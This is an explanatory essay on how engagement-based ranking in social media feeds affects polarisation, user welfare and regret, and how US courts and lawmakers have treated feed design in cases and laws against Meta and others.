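The best-known case is Facebook's 2018 "meaningful social interactions" change, which gave more weight to comments, reactions and reshares. The company wanted people to spend less time passively watching videos and more time talking to friends and family. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it did well under the new formula. One Polish party's social media team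 estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties may be glad to blame Facebook for their own choices, but the account fits the incentive, which didn't depend on a party's politics.

Ordinary users respond to rewards too. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied the tweets of 7,331 Twitter users. People who received more likes and retweets than usual for expressing outrage were more likely to express it later. In experiments on a mock social network, participants also learned to post more outrage when it earned more likes. These rewards came from other users, but a ranking that shows outraged posts to more people gives those posts more chances to earn likes and retweets.

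What people see may affect what they write, even without a reward. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that people who saw less toxic content posted less of it. A ranking that promotes hostile posts could therefore lead readers, as well as professional creators, to write more of them.

None of the feed-switching experiments could measure this loop fully. They changed what a few thousand people saw on platforms with many millions of users, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently. Stray, Baker and colleagues expect that their alternatives would reduce polarisation more if a platform applied them to everyone, partly because creators would adapt. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever a classifier rates as constructive. Testing their prediction would require changing the ranking for a whole country or language community and comparing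 it with others.

### Polarised attention without engagement ranking

Some researchers doubt that ranking is the main cause. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a simple social network whose users were language models with political profiles. The users could post, repost and follow one another, but no algorithm predicted their behaviour. The network still developed partisan echo chambers, a small elite that received most of the attention, and an advantage for more partisan voices. Larooij and Törnberg then tried six remedies, including a chronological feed, and found modest improvements at best. The chronological feed spread attention more evenly but gave extreme content a greater advantage.

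The Meta experiment offers some support from real users. Like-minded sources still supplied 48.1% of the chronological Facebook feed, about nine-tenths of their share in the ranked feed. Most of the one-sidedness therefore came from the friends, pages and groups people were connected to, although earlier rankings may have influenced those connections.

One reply is that the simulated network still had an engagement loop. Reposts determined which posts spread further, and users followed the accounts they discovered that way. The simulation suggests that users' reactions alone can sustain such a loop, but it doesn't show how much predictive ranking adds.

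Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) point out in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* that researchers have yet to validate societies of simulated users, built from language models, against the collective behaviour of real people. Their paper instead fits a simpler model to Italian Twitter users' retweets of politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. One part of the model determines which posts each user sees, and another determines whether the user retweets them. In every case except March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy, the model described the change from one month to the next better than assuming no change did.

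Pisani and colleagues then simulated a chronological feed. In every month, users' attention spread across more accounts and the audiences of different politicians and outlets overlapped more, though retweets fell modestly. They argue that experiments like Meta's would miss this because it is a change in how a whole audience divides, not in any one person's opinions.

This contradicts Larooij and Törnberg's pessimism about chronological feeds, but this model has gaps too. It treats the politicians' and outlets' posts as fixed, so they can't adapt to the new feed. It also assumes that users only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before, so they never discover new ones. On X, the discovery of new accounts seems to be how the ranking kept its influence after the ranking itself ended.

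## Whether longer use means people are better served

A ranking system that keeps people longer may be serving them better, and companies have good reasons to learn from behaviour. Behavioural data is plentiful, because almost every visit adds to the log, while few people answer surveys. It is also hard to fake, because a viewer can praise a documentary she never watched but has to spend an hour to watch an hour of it. Whether people finish a film usually depends on whether they enjoy it. Anyone who dislikes a service can leave, so a company that wastes its users' time should eventually lose them.

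Experiments support part of this defence. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Several platforms had kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, and those users spent much less time on the platform and were less likely to keep coming back. On Twitter, they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. This gap didn't close over time, though it should have if engagement ranking mostly annoyed people and they grew tired of it.

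Publishers can fake their behaviour more easily than viewers can. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 Facebook analysis of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. It found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, mostly by copying posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement. The clicks were real but a poor guide to the quality of the pages.

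### An impulsive self and a reflective self

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self compares the whole session with whatever else the user could be doing, and they treat its preferences as the user's real ones. They introduce the model with the example of a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps, and who may want more or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away.

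In a simplified version, a user sees one video, and after each video her impulsive self starts another with probability *p*. On average, she watches 1/(1 − *p*) videos. Each is worth 0.8 to her reflective self, but the time it takes is worth 1. If *p* is 0.5, she watches two videos on average and loses 0.4. If the company finds videos that raise *p* to 0.9, she watches ten on average and loses 2, although the change is a fivefold improvement when measured by session length.

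A user whose reflective self expected a loss would not have opened the app, so this example only fits someone who misjudged how long she would stay or who started watching because a friend sent her a link. In the full model, the user knows the average value of a visit to her and stays away if it is negative.

Her session then has two phases. At first, each item gives her an average value of *v*, and after each one she remains interested with probability *q*. Once her interest ends, further items are worth nothing to her, but she keeps watching for as long as her impulsive self responds, which happens with probability *p* each time. If *W* is the value of the time that one item takes, then:

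Expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The table shows what happens as *p* rises when *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items she wanted | Extra items | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
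| 0.75 | stays away | – | 0 |

A company that gradually raised *p* would see sessions grow longer until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, when only *p* changes, the longest session she will accept leaves her with no net benefit. Her freedom to leave therefore protects her from a service that is worse than nothing, but the company can remove almost all of her benefit before she goes. In the model, the company wants to make its users happy but goes wrong because it uses session length to measure happiness.

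### When engagement and welfare rise together

If the impulsive self plays no part, so that *p* is 0, longer sessions can mean that users are better served. With the same values of *v* and *W*, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the session from five items to ten and doubles the net benefit from 2.5 to 5. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove, more generally, that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement brings users close to the best outcome available.

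The condition about equal value matters even when *p* is 0. Suppose the items that raise *q* to 0.9 are worth only 1.2 each. The session still doubles to ten items, but the net benefit falls to 2. A long series of instructional videos can have this effect when one short video would have been enough.

Moreish content may also be more enjoyable. If *v* is 1.5 + *p* and *q* is 0.8, the user's net benefit rises until *p* reaches about 0.55, where she watches about 6 items and her net benefit is 4. Engagement keeps rising until *p* is about 0.87, where she watches nearly 12 items and her net benefit is zero. A company that looked only at session length couldn't tell when it had passed the point where she benefits most.

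The company could find out in other ways whether longer use means people are better served. If sessions grow longer while fewer people visit, the content has probably become harder to stop watching, because users with better things to do leave first. The company could also suggest breaks, which give people who have lost interest a chance to stop. Those who still want to watch will carry on, so a large drop in viewing would suggest that many people had been watching after they lost interest.

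The model's weakest assumption is that the reflective self decides whether to open the app. In the Danish trial of teenagers, a six-second wait removed more than half of all visits, which suggests they had not weighed up each visit beforehand. The model also leaves out habit, which can bring people back whether or not the last visit was worthwhile. If impulse and habit start many visits, frequent returns are weaker evidence of benefit than the model implies.

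### Evidence of regret

Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules get more engagement on average, even when people say afterwards that they dislike them. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a later internal analysis found that posts with very high reach were more likely than average to get "bad for the world" ratings from users. But both findings are about individual posts, and someone can dislike a few posts without regretting the visit.

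To assess time spent, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they want to use a platform and subtracting that from how long they actually use it. In their model, the difference is *p*/(1 − *p*), so it measures moreishness directly. In the digital addiction experiment, most participants chose time limits that cut their own use, which is a behavioural counterpart to this survey measure. But a company shouldn't simply minimise regret, because someone who never opens the app has none and may be missing something she would value.

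Another approach is to see how people feel without the product. In a Stanford University experiment, about 36,000 people were to avoid Facebook and Instagram for up to six weeks. Roya News' *36,000 people take part in study on social media break experiment* (2026) reports that reduced use improved participants' emotional well-being. This counts against the idea that time spent measures happiness. It doesn't settle whether the platforms were worth using, because people may accept a slightly worse mood in exchange for news or hearing from friends.

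### Staying because everyone else does

Whether a user gains from a platform also depends on the alternative, which other people's use can make worse. Suppose a student's social life is worth 10 to her if nobody on campus uses an app. If everyone else uses it, her social life is worth 4 without the app and 6 with it. She joins, and would lose 2 by leaving, but she is 4 worse off than if the app had never existed.

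Economists call this a product market trap. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues looked for one among American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), and they give the main figures in a policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They asked more than 1,000 students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the researchers might later make them a real offer at a random price, but only if their answers implied that they would accept it.

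The researchers then varied what other people would do in the scenario. In one version, they would also ask the other participants at the student's university to deactivate. In another, everyone taking part there, including the student, would deactivate, and the researchers asked how much she would pay for that or need to be paid to accept it. The table gives the average values for four weeks. A negative value means that students would pay to have the platform switched off.

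| What students valued | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users' own access, with others still using it | $55 | $47 |
| Users' own access, with others asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| The platform on campus, users only | −$24 | −$6 |
| The platform on campus, including non-users | −$43 | −$9 |

TikTok users would on average have paid $24 to have the app removed for everyone on their campus, including themselves. An economist using the standard method would look only at the first row and conclude that the app was worth $55 a month to them.

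On this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. When asked directly, however, more Instagram users (57%) than TikTok users (33%) preferred a world without the platform. Four weeks without TikTok on one campus is not the same as a world without it, but the gap between the two results leaves the share of trapped users uncertain. Students who live and study together may also have more to fear from being left out than older people do.

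General dislike of technology can't explain the answers, because only 5% of students wanted a world without Maps, which has no social side. Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished they could switch off for everyone. The most common reason was fear of missing out, which was the main reason for 40% of TikTok users and 76% of Instagram users.

A trap like this can arise without a recommender, and the experiment did not test one. It matters here because a trapped student looks like a satisfied one in a company's data, since both keep returning and watching. An ordinary A/B test wouldn't reveal the difference either, because it changes the product for some users while their friends carry on as before.

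### Asking people about what they saw

A company can change the objective by adding surveys. It asks people about a random sample of the items they have just seen, for example whether a post was worth their time, and trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It then adds the prediction to the ranking sum. Random sampling avoids some of the bias in likes and comments, most of which come from a small minority of users.

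Cunningham and colleagues report that five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys, but answers are scarce and hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether posts are worth their time, people rate most of them 4 or 5 out of 5, which does little to separate good posts from adequate ones.

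Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses viewer surveys to help rank short videos. Facebook asks randomly selected viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict whether the rating will be favourable, and the ranking system promotes or demotes videos based on these predictions. The predictions were right 71.5% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the rules Facebook used before.

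In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Users seem to have got videos they liked better, without any loss of engagement for the company.

But the survey doesn't measure whether people are glad they spent the evening watching. A chess fan still awake at two in the morning can truthfully give another chess video a 5. Meta also presents the system as a way to bring people back to the app, and reports that every use of the model improved its main retention metrics. A survey that a company keeps because it raises retention can't serve as an independent check on whether retention is good for people. When Facebook's "bad for the world" model led people to open the app less often, the company chose a weaker version.

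Companies can also choose survey questions that produce the answers they need. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have tried different wordings to find ones that agree with their existing measures of quality, and that an innocuous question can help justify a controversial demotion. Creators might also raise predicted survey scores, whether or not viewers are more satisfied. Meta's survey model uses the main system's predictions of behaviour as inputs, so a creator who learns to attract more likes might raise the survey score too.

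### Quality scores and longer tests

A quality score rates an item the same way for every viewer, for example as clickbait, spam or tabloid material. The scores come from paid raters, classifiers trained on their judgements, or simple rules. Publishers can learn what passes a classifier, as they learned what earned clicks. Approval from people who usually disagree is harder to game, because one side can't produce it alone. In a 2020 Facebook study, comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality.

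Ranking by quality often reduces use at first and increases it later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects several tests in which the early effect was the opposite of the later one.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
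| Facebook removed some quality scores from a test group's ranking | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent above the control group's after a year |
| Bing made its search results less relevant | Users put more effort into searching | Users came back less often |

In each case, a company that judged by early use would have picked the version people eventually used less. Most industry experiments last two weeks or less. Workshop participants said that changes to social media ranking can take about a month to produce half of their long-term effect on daily active users. If the same proportion of the remaining effect appears each day, a two-week test captures only about 29% of the total.

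These reversals are exceptions. Sigerson and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, and most thought that effects rarely change direction, apart from a few areas such as content quality and pricing. In a review of 200 Netflix tests, the two-week result would have led to the same decision as the two-month result in 95% of cases.

That is reassuring for a company that wants to predict how many users it will have, but it only compares two measures of use. The trapped students would count as retained however long the test ran, and so would people with a strong habit.

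Teams can also game the short-term measures they use to predict long-term results. Suppose past experiments show that users who are active after 7 days are also more likely to be active after 60. A team that wants to look good on the 60-day goal can send everyone a notification every seventh day. More users will be active at day 7, but this will no longer predict activity at day 60, because they came back for the notification rather than for anything they liked about the service. Sigerson and colleagues call this "metric gaming" and recommend running at least a few long experiments to check whether the short-term measure still predicts the long-term result.

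### Controls that few people use

Settings let people state what they want without a survey, by choosing topics, muting words, or asking to see less of something. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most of the platforms in the workshop, only a few per cent of users touched any control other than following accounts. Controls that so few people use can do little to raise or lower total use.

Low uptake of an optional setting doesn't show that people are happy with the default. When Meta let users hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% chose to do so. When it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. These figures can't both be good measures of how many people prefer to hide likes, so a company that offers a control but leaves it off has largely made the decision for its users.

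The few people who do use controls provide useful information. In 2022, Facebook trained a model to predict what people would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time improved by 3.3%, and what Facebook called "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10%. Organised groups can abuse the same buttons by reporting or hiding posts they don't want others to see. Platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or giving more weight to users with a reliable record.

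*Alexandria* (2025) offers much finer control. The software re-ranks a person's X feed as they use it, according to values they pick from a library. In an experiment with 257 X users, some could choose from the whole library and others from a single list of between 6 and 32 values. Participants spent ten minutes adjusting and using their feeds. In separate interviews and trials, people preferred the full library. Ten minutes of paid participation can't show whether people would keep adjusting a feed at home, where most leave much simpler settings alone.

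### Users who steer the feed

People who ignore the settings may try to steer their recommendations through their ordinary behaviour. A listener might skip a song she loves because she doesn't want a week of similar ones. Cen's *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms* describes an experiment that tested whether people do this, in which 750 participants used a purpose-built music player.

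The researchers told some participants that the algorithm used likes and dislikes, told others that it used listening time, and told the rest nothing about it. They also told half of the participants that their behaviour would shape their own recommendations, and the other half that it would go into general data about preferences. Everyone used the same interface and heard the same songs.

Both pieces of information changed what people did. For instance, participants used the like and dislike buttons more when they expected personal recommendations. Cen notes that behaviours the instructions hadn't mentioned also changed, which makes it less likely that people were doing what they thought the researchers wanted. In a survey afterwards, many said they often did the same on services such as Spotify and TikTok.

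Users sometimes skip items they like in order to steer their recommendations, which complicates the claim that behaviour is hard to fake. The system logs these skips as dislikes, and the meaning of a skip can change whenever users form a new theory about the algorithm. But steering takes thought, so a deliberate skip may reveal more about what users want on reflection than an hour of passive viewing does. A record of the skip alone does not show whether the user was steering or disliked the item.

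Some users try to steer other people's feeds. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 had at some point engaged with content, or avoided it, to do this. Campaigners on TikTok have urged readers to boost books by marginalised authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues model such a campaign. In their model, most readers like popular books, and a minority like quite different ones. A system with limited data keeps only the strongest patterns in people's ratings, so it can lose the minority's taste entirely and recommend popular books to everyone. If enough mainstream readers deliberately rate a niche book highly, that pattern becomes strong enough to survive, and the system starts recommending the book to people who would like it. If they overdo it, the system treats them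 as niche readers and their own recommendations get worse.

They also simulated a campaign with data from the book site Goodreads. Recommendations for the intended readers improved significantly, with little loss of overall accuracy. However, 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular books took part in the simulation, far more than a real campaign could expect.

The campaigners protest against the algorithm by engaging more, so in the model a platform that values total engagement gains from an effective campaign. If the platform took the rise in engagement as a sign that everyone was enjoying the site more, it would be wrong about the campaigners, whose ratings overstated how much they liked the books.

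### Ranking by what people say they want

A more direct approach would rank items by stated preference. Milli and colleagues' feed of this kind contained less anger but was more one-sided, and they never put it into use, so its effect on time spent is unknown. Stated preferences can also mislead when people answer as they think they should, or when earlier recommendations have shaped what they want. Penalties on preference shift are meant to address the latter problem.

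Questions about single posts can't capture effects that build up over months. WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, an essay by some of the researchers involved, describes a plan to train Facebook's feed on such effects. Over three months, the researchers would repeatedly ask consenting users about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice. They would model how each person's answers related over time to the sources and topics in their feed. In a second round, the system would choose posts that the model predicted would lead to better answers.

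The first round alone could easily be misleading, because people with supportive friends probably see more posts from friends and also report more support, even if the posts don't affect how supported they feel. Changing people's feeds and asking them again in the second round would help to test whether the posts have an effect.

The researchers had not yet run the experiment when they wrote the essay, and the effects may be hard to detect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A Facebook survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being after the "meaningful social interactions" change. Answers to questions about specific experiences change more, which favours this experiment because the researchers plan to ask about support and advice. Those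 answers would also be easier to improve in a narrow way, since a system rewarded for reports of good advice might fill the feed with advice.

In an unusual arrangement, Meta paid for the university's part of the work, but the outside researchers took no pay, wrote key parts of the code and secured a contractual right to publish. They argue that only an experiment on a live platform can show whether this kind of ranking works, and that laws are unlikely to make a company cooperate so closely.

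### The "Better Feeds" proposals

Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) combine several of these remedies in *Better Feeds*, a report by the Knight-Georgetown Institute's working group on recommender systems. They want platforms to optimise for "long-term user value", which they define as outcomes that match people's deliberative, forward-looking preferences. These preferences are close to those of the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

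They don't ask platforms to abandon engagement. Instead, they would give more weight to behaviour that takes thought or states a preference clearly, such as saving a post, changing a setting or answering a survey, and less to quick likes and passive scrolling. Their main proposals are:

- Platforms would publish the data and weights in their rankings, their measures of long-term user value, and the metrics by which they judge the teams that design the system.
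- Users would have a choice of recommenders, at least one of which would aim for long-term value. Minors would get such a recommender by default, or a non-personalised one if the platform didn't know enough about what was valuable to them.
- Platforms would continuously withhold design changes from some users for at least 12 months, publish the combined results and submit them to an independent audit.

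Effort is an imperfect sign of reflection. Writing a reply takes more effort than liking a post, yet X found that its reply predictor was promoting ragebait. Moehring and colleagues acknowledge that someone may write a long comment while ranting. They also list long-term retention among the clear signals of what users want, which is more doubtful, since people also stay out of habit or because their friends do.

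Each platform would choose its own measure of long-term value, so it could choose retention and carry on much as before. The disclosure rules would at least make that choice visible. Publishing the metrics used to evaluate product teams may matter most, since a company can announce a measure of user value and still reward its engineers for daily active users.

The year-long tests would catch reversals like the one with Facebook's notifications, though perhaps not the one with its quality scores, which the company reported after two years. They would not detect a product market trap, because people in the withheld group would still have friends who used the changed product, and the comparison would leave out any harm to them from those friends' use. To measure that harm, a platform would have to change the product for a whole campus or town at once, or ask people what they would pay to have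 it switched off for everyone.

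## How courts and regulators separate design from content

In the United States, anyone who sues over harm from a social media feed has to overcome two legal protections, Section 230 and the First Amendment. Both concern content, so claimants benefit if they can argue that a feed holds people's attention whatever the posts are about.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) stops courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the person who wrote it but not Meta. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to allow as expression protected by the First Amendment. A law telling platforms to show teenagers fewer posts about dieting would therefore be hard to defend.

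Claimants have sued over design rather than content. The New Mexico Department of Justice, for example, focused its case on Meta's own conduct in designing and maintaining its products. The disputed features, which the company rather than its users chose, are usually endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, like counts and recommendation algorithms.

This argument is difficult to apply to recommendation algorithms because the available legal protection depends on whether a ranking is the company's own speech, and judges have described rankings both ways. Section 230 covers only other people's speech, so it doesn't protect a ranking that is the company's own, though the First Amendment may. If a ranking isn't speech at all, the First Amendment doesn't apply, but the company can claim Section 230 protection by saying that it merely passed on other people's posts.

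### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive products that harmed a young user, and awarded $6 million. According to Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), the design claims in such cases cover endless scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications. The trial judge held that Section 230 didn't apply because the claims concerned product design and other matters that were not speech.

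In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

The jurors heard evidence about Meta's aims, such as internal "milestones" for daily Instagram use. That evidence can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of the other features. The plaintiff used them all together, and nobody can observe how she would have fared with autoplay and notifications but a chronological feed instead of a ranked one.

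### New Mexico's two trials

New Mexico's case against Meta had two phases, and only the second was mainly about design. In the first, a jury decided whether Meta had misled the public under the state's Unfair Practices Act. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the jurors counted violations by estimating how many people under 18 would not have used the platforms if they had known the risks. They arrived at 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. A company could in principle avoid this kind of penalty by disclosing the risks, without changing its feed.

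In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that the platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right that belongs to the general public. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment.

Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory, arguing that a court could make a factory stop its emissions but not close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against them, treating the platforms as the factory, posts and advertisements as its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution. The comparison has a weakness, because smoke is easy to tell apart from a factory's products, while an hour of watching videos at midnight is both use of the product and, according to the state, part of the harm.

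On Section 230, Biedscheid asked whether the duty that Meta had allegedly broken came from its role as a publisher. He found no binding authority and relied on three decisions from elsewhere, which support the design theory to different degrees:

- In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the claim concerned Snapchat's "Speed Filter" and a system of rewards that together encouraged dangerous behaviour. Snap had made both itself, so the claim didn't depend on anyone's posts.
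- In a 2025 Nevada case against TikTok, the claim was that the company had knowingly used addictive features to keep young people on the app.
- In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died after trying it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own "expressive activity".

The claim in *Anderson* depended on what was in the video. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the platform because its recommendations were its own expression. That reasoning could help a platform that invokes the First Amendment.

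### What the New Mexico evidence measured

Meta's internal documents gave the court good evidence of what it had built. A May 2020 presentation had a diagram in which "Fewer Notifications" led to "Fewer Sessions" and then to "Less Time Spent". Another, from June 2023, described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms". Witnesses discussed a 2018 internal report that treated autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like". Arvind Narayanan, testifying as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta could have optimised its recommendations for other goals. None of this evidence measures how much time or harm each feature added.

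The evidence that came closest to isolating the recommender's effect concerned adults seeking out children. In a 2019 internal assessment, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. In 2020, a Meta employee wrote that one feature, "People You May Know", was responsible for 80% of improper connections between adults and minors. Neither figure involves autoplay or endless scrolling. A system that recommends accounts by predicted engagement, without accounting for the user's motive, will serve a predator's interest in minors as it would any other interest.

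The evidence on mental health was much broader. Zachary Ward, an expert witness, combined a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students with published research to estimate that one in ten people aged 11 to 17 in the state had at least one mental health concern they would not have had without social media. He adjusted for the other influences recorded in the survey, but it's hard to tell from a survey taken at one time whether social media made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to it. His estimate also covers social media in general, including messages between friends and apps that Meta doesn't own. The court noted that 57% of American teenagers used TikTok daily and 50% used Instagram.

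Meta's experts said that research had not definitively established that social media causes such harm. Judge Biedscheid thought their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together. The state also had to prove less than a scientist would require. Meta's conduct had to be a significant link in causing the harm, but other causes could contribute. The judge could therefore find Meta liable without separating the effects of Instagram from those of TikTok, or the effects of ranking from those of like counts.

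### The changes the judge would not order

Biedscheid ordered some changes to the platforms. Stocktonia reports that he limited minors to 90 hours a month, and *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the teen-safety measures run for five years. But he refused to make Meta change its algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. KANW (2026), a New Mexico radio station, reports that he repeatedly cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons.

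This looks inconsistent, since he had just held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from a claim about design. Pixel Envy's *Judge Orders Meta to Create $567M Abatement Fund for Child Harms* quotes his explanation that autoplay and endless scrolling have a "direct effect" on how content is presented. The two positions may be compatible, because a company held liable for harm can choose how to reduce it, whereas a court that orders a company to alter its ranking is deciding how the company presents posts. A limit on hours avoids this problem because it applies equally to every post.

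He also called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational". A judge has to be able to tell whether a company has obeyed an order. That is easy if the order sets a limit of 90 hours, but hard if it tells the company to optimise for well-being, which even the platforms' own researchers struggle to measure.

Meta said that it would appeal, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

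### The states' trial and settlement

The largest case, which 29 states brought against Meta in federal court in 2023, ended before a verdict. The states alleged that Meta had designed features that addict children, hidden the risks and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. In June 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to have the claims thrown out before trial. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that she found factual disputes over deception and harmful design, which a trial would have to resolve.

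The trial opened in Oakland on 18 August with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not have bound the judge. On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that Rogers approved the deal the same day. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Because Meta consented to the judgment, there is no ruling on design for either side to appeal. Individuals and school districts can still pursue their own claims.

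The payments in Meta's $17 billion settlement with states run over ten years, and roughly 30% of the total depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar restrictions and also paying, according to EPIC, a privacy group. The full sum would average about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue, which the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) gives as $201 billion. The required product changes probably affect the feedback loop more than the money does.

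*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main changes for users under 18. They get two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts these limits. Meta must block notifications overnight and during school hours. Teenagers can also choose a feed without personalisation. EPIC adds that they can turn off autoplay and that parents can make either setting the default.

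The daily limit changes what the company gains from the ranking formula without changing the formula itself. If a teenager would otherwise spend three hours a day on Instagram, better predictions of what she will watch can't extend her time once she reaches the limit. If she spends 40 minutes, the company has the same incentive as before to keep her longer. The optional feed acts on the loop more directly, but few people change optional settings. The states raised a similar problem at the trial when they questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about a feature that suggested taking a break. Ruwitch (2026), in *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, reports that they accused him of promoting it in public even though very few teenagers used it.

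Before the settlement, the jury heard from two Meta whistleblowers and the plaintiffs' psychology expert, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*. One whistleblower, former engineering director Arturo Béjar, testified that Meta's product design focused on how often and for how long people used its apps. His testimony concerned the company's priorities across all its features, and no court decided how much it proved.

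### California's law on personalised feeds

California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976) targets the feedback loop itself. It bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed" without parental consent, and defines such a feed by how it works, as a personalised stream built from the user's past behaviour. The provisions in dispute also limit a minor's default feed to an hour a day.

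Meta (2025) challenged the law under the First Amendment, pointing out that California itself calls such services an important tool for sharing information. TikTok and YouTube also sued. On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the main provisions while the cases continue, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. As Stanciuc (2026) describes in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, Davila reasoned that a platform expresses a value judgement when it bans posts about self-harm, but not when its algorithm recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, which doesn't require anyone at the company to think cats are good. He called such a feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

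His distinction fits a content-blind objective well. A system that ranks by predicted watch time would promote dog videos on the same terms as cat videos, and the company expresses no opinion about either. The mirror comparison fits less well, because a feed can change what people want and what it shows depends on weights the company picked. Changing the weight given to replies, for example, can move exposure from politics to pets. Platforms also combine engagement predictions with demotions and quality scores, which look like value judgements by Davila's test.

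Davila made a preliminary ruling on legal arguments, without a trial to establish how much personalised ranking adds to use or harm. The companies could still win the case or an appeal.

The four American outcomes reach into the feed to different depths. A dash means that these sources mention no rule.

| Outcome | Time limit for minors | Autoplay | Ranking by past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict | None (damages only) | None (damages only) | None (damages only) |
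| New Mexico order | 90 hours a month | Judge declined to change it | Judge declined to change it |
| States' settlement | 2 hours a day unless a parent lifts it | Users can turn it off | Users can turn it off |
| SB 976 | 1 hour a day by default | – | Off unless a parent consents |

### The European case against TikTok

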